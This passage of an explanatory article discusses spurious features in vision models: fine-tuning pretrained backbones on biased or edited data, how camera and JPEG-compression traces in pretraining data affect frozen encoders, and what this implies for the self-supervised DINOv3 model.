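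Their controlled tests also didn't include SimCLR, BYOL or an autoencoder. The theorem applies whether the initial weights were learned with or without labels, but the two kinds of pretraining could still produce different features.

Fine-tuning on biased labels doesn't necessarily remove the core feature from the backbone. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 40.4%, but Deep Feature Reweighting raised it to 78.2%. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender, the spurious feature in CelebA, became harder to decode from many backbones after training on that dataset. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the spurious feature did not become consistently easier or harder to decode.

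A pretrained model can be more robust when fine-tuned on a small, balanced dataset than on a much larger one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited a few CelebA photographs of women, changing blond hair to another colour or the reverse. The dataset included both versions of each photograph, so age, hairstyle and everything else were equally common in the two classes. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, while fine-tuning it on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach a similar accuracy.

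The 64 images included no men, yet the pretrained model performed better on men than models trained from scratch. This fits the argument that pretraining supplies what the fine-tuning data lack. It also suggests using a small set of edited images as an alternative to collecting a large balanced set, although this requires knowing the core feature and being able to edit it cleanly, which is easier for hair colour than for the signs of a tumour.

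On FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with Deep Feature Reweighting, which fits a new head to the model. Each method alone gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods corrected mostly different images.

### Camera traces

General image collections contain spurious features of their own, including some that people can't see. Camera lenses, sensors and JPEG compression all leave faint traces in a photograph. If sports photographs tend to be taken with long lenses, for example, the lens's traces can help a network guess the subject.

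Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 frozen encoders for traces of how an image was captured and processed. Eleven encoders were supervised, 12 were self-supervised (versions of DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3) and 24 were trained on images with text, including CLIP. The researchers processed ImageNet photographs in several ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from each encoder's output. With the best image–text encoders, the classifier identified which of six JPEG compression settings had been used with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 17% by chance. The self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

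The type of camera also affected which images an encoder placed close together. For each photograph, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for a CLIP model, 58.3% for MoCo v3, 57.1% for a supervised ConvNeXt, 54.1% for DINOv2 and 53.1% for a supervised vision transformer. Image–text training gave the highest figures, but the figures for supervised and self-supervised encoders overlapped.

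An encoder could contain these traces without their affecting recognition, so the researchers also tested whether they did. For each test image, they gave the training images of the correct class one JPEG setting and all other training images a different one. The test image shared its setting either with the correct class or with the wrong ones. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both cases. Accuracy changed the most for image–text encoders and the least for self-supervised ones.

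They tested the same idea on 730 pairs of real photographs, each pair showing one scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. The task was to find a given photograph's partner among other candidates. Every encoder did worse when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One model's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this sensitivity to correlations in the pretraining data. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, applied it to a chosen share of the images in that class, and gave the rest random settings. They trained a supervised ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset. As this share rose, the network retained more information about compression, and compression interfered more with recognition. Sensitivity to resizing and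 camera type also rose, although they had varied only the JPEG settings.

The natural correlations in ImageNet are weak. Cramér's V between class and JPEG setting was 0.047 in ImageNet-1K and 0.067 in ImageNet-21K, yet networks trained on ImageNet-21K were consistently more sensitive. A larger collection can therefore improve a network's representation of birds while making it more dependent on another feature.

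Stojnić and colleagues found a similar effect with image–text training. They drew three sets of 6.4 million images from the web collection Re-LAION-2B. V between caption topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation were the most easily misled by camera type and the least accurate on ImageNet.

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity of DINO and DINOv2 to training without labels or captions that the traces could help predict. These models are still not immune, because two crops of a photograph share the same camera and compression, which can help match the crops. But DINOv2 also uses strong colour changes, conversion to greyscale and blurring, and the researchers found that these augmentations help a supervised network as well. In the table, "distraction" is the difference in accuracy between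 the favourable and unfavourable arrangements of JPEG settings or cameras. The correction after training is a linear layer that they trained to hide the JPEG setting while keeping the representation close to the original.

| Supervised ResNet-50 | JPEG setting identified | JPEG distraction (points) | Camera distraction (points) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
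| With the extra augmentations | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| With a correction after training | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| With both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Augmentation alone roughly halved both kinds of distraction and lowered accuracy by about one point. Ramos and colleagues also found that adding such augmentations to image–text training greatly reduced the influence of image processing. Much of the apparent advantage of label-free training could therefore come from its augmentations, as with source heads on Camelyon17.

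### DINOv3

Recent self-supervised models are far larger than the ones in most of these comparisons. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as a ResNet-50. They followed the DINOv2 method, using a large curated image collection mixed with a little ImageNet-1K. Large models of this kind tend to lose detail in their representations of individual patches during long training runs, so the researchers added a step called Gram anchoring to prevent this.

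DINOv3 is designed for use as a frozen backbone. Used this way, it scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, and 63.0 on ADE20K, which tests labelling every pixel. The DINOv3 paper reports that the model beats specialised fine-tuned systems on both tasks and performs about as well as CLIP-type models at recognising whole images. Label-free pretraining therefore no longer has the low general accuracy that limited the small SimCLR and SimSiam backbones.

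Siméoni and colleagues also describe self-supervised models as robust to changes in the input distribution. This helps when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera is moved to a new forest, but a classification head trained on biased labels can still use the background. The COCO and ADE20K scores are averages over many images and don't measure how often a classifier built on DINOv3 would mislabel a waterbird on land.

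Neither study of camera traces included DINOv3, so the results for DINO and DINOv2 are only a rough guide to its sensitivity to these traces. Freezing the backbone would preserve any such sensitivity in every classifier built on it. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate the 7-billion-parameter one, and these could inherit its shortcuts as well as its abilities.
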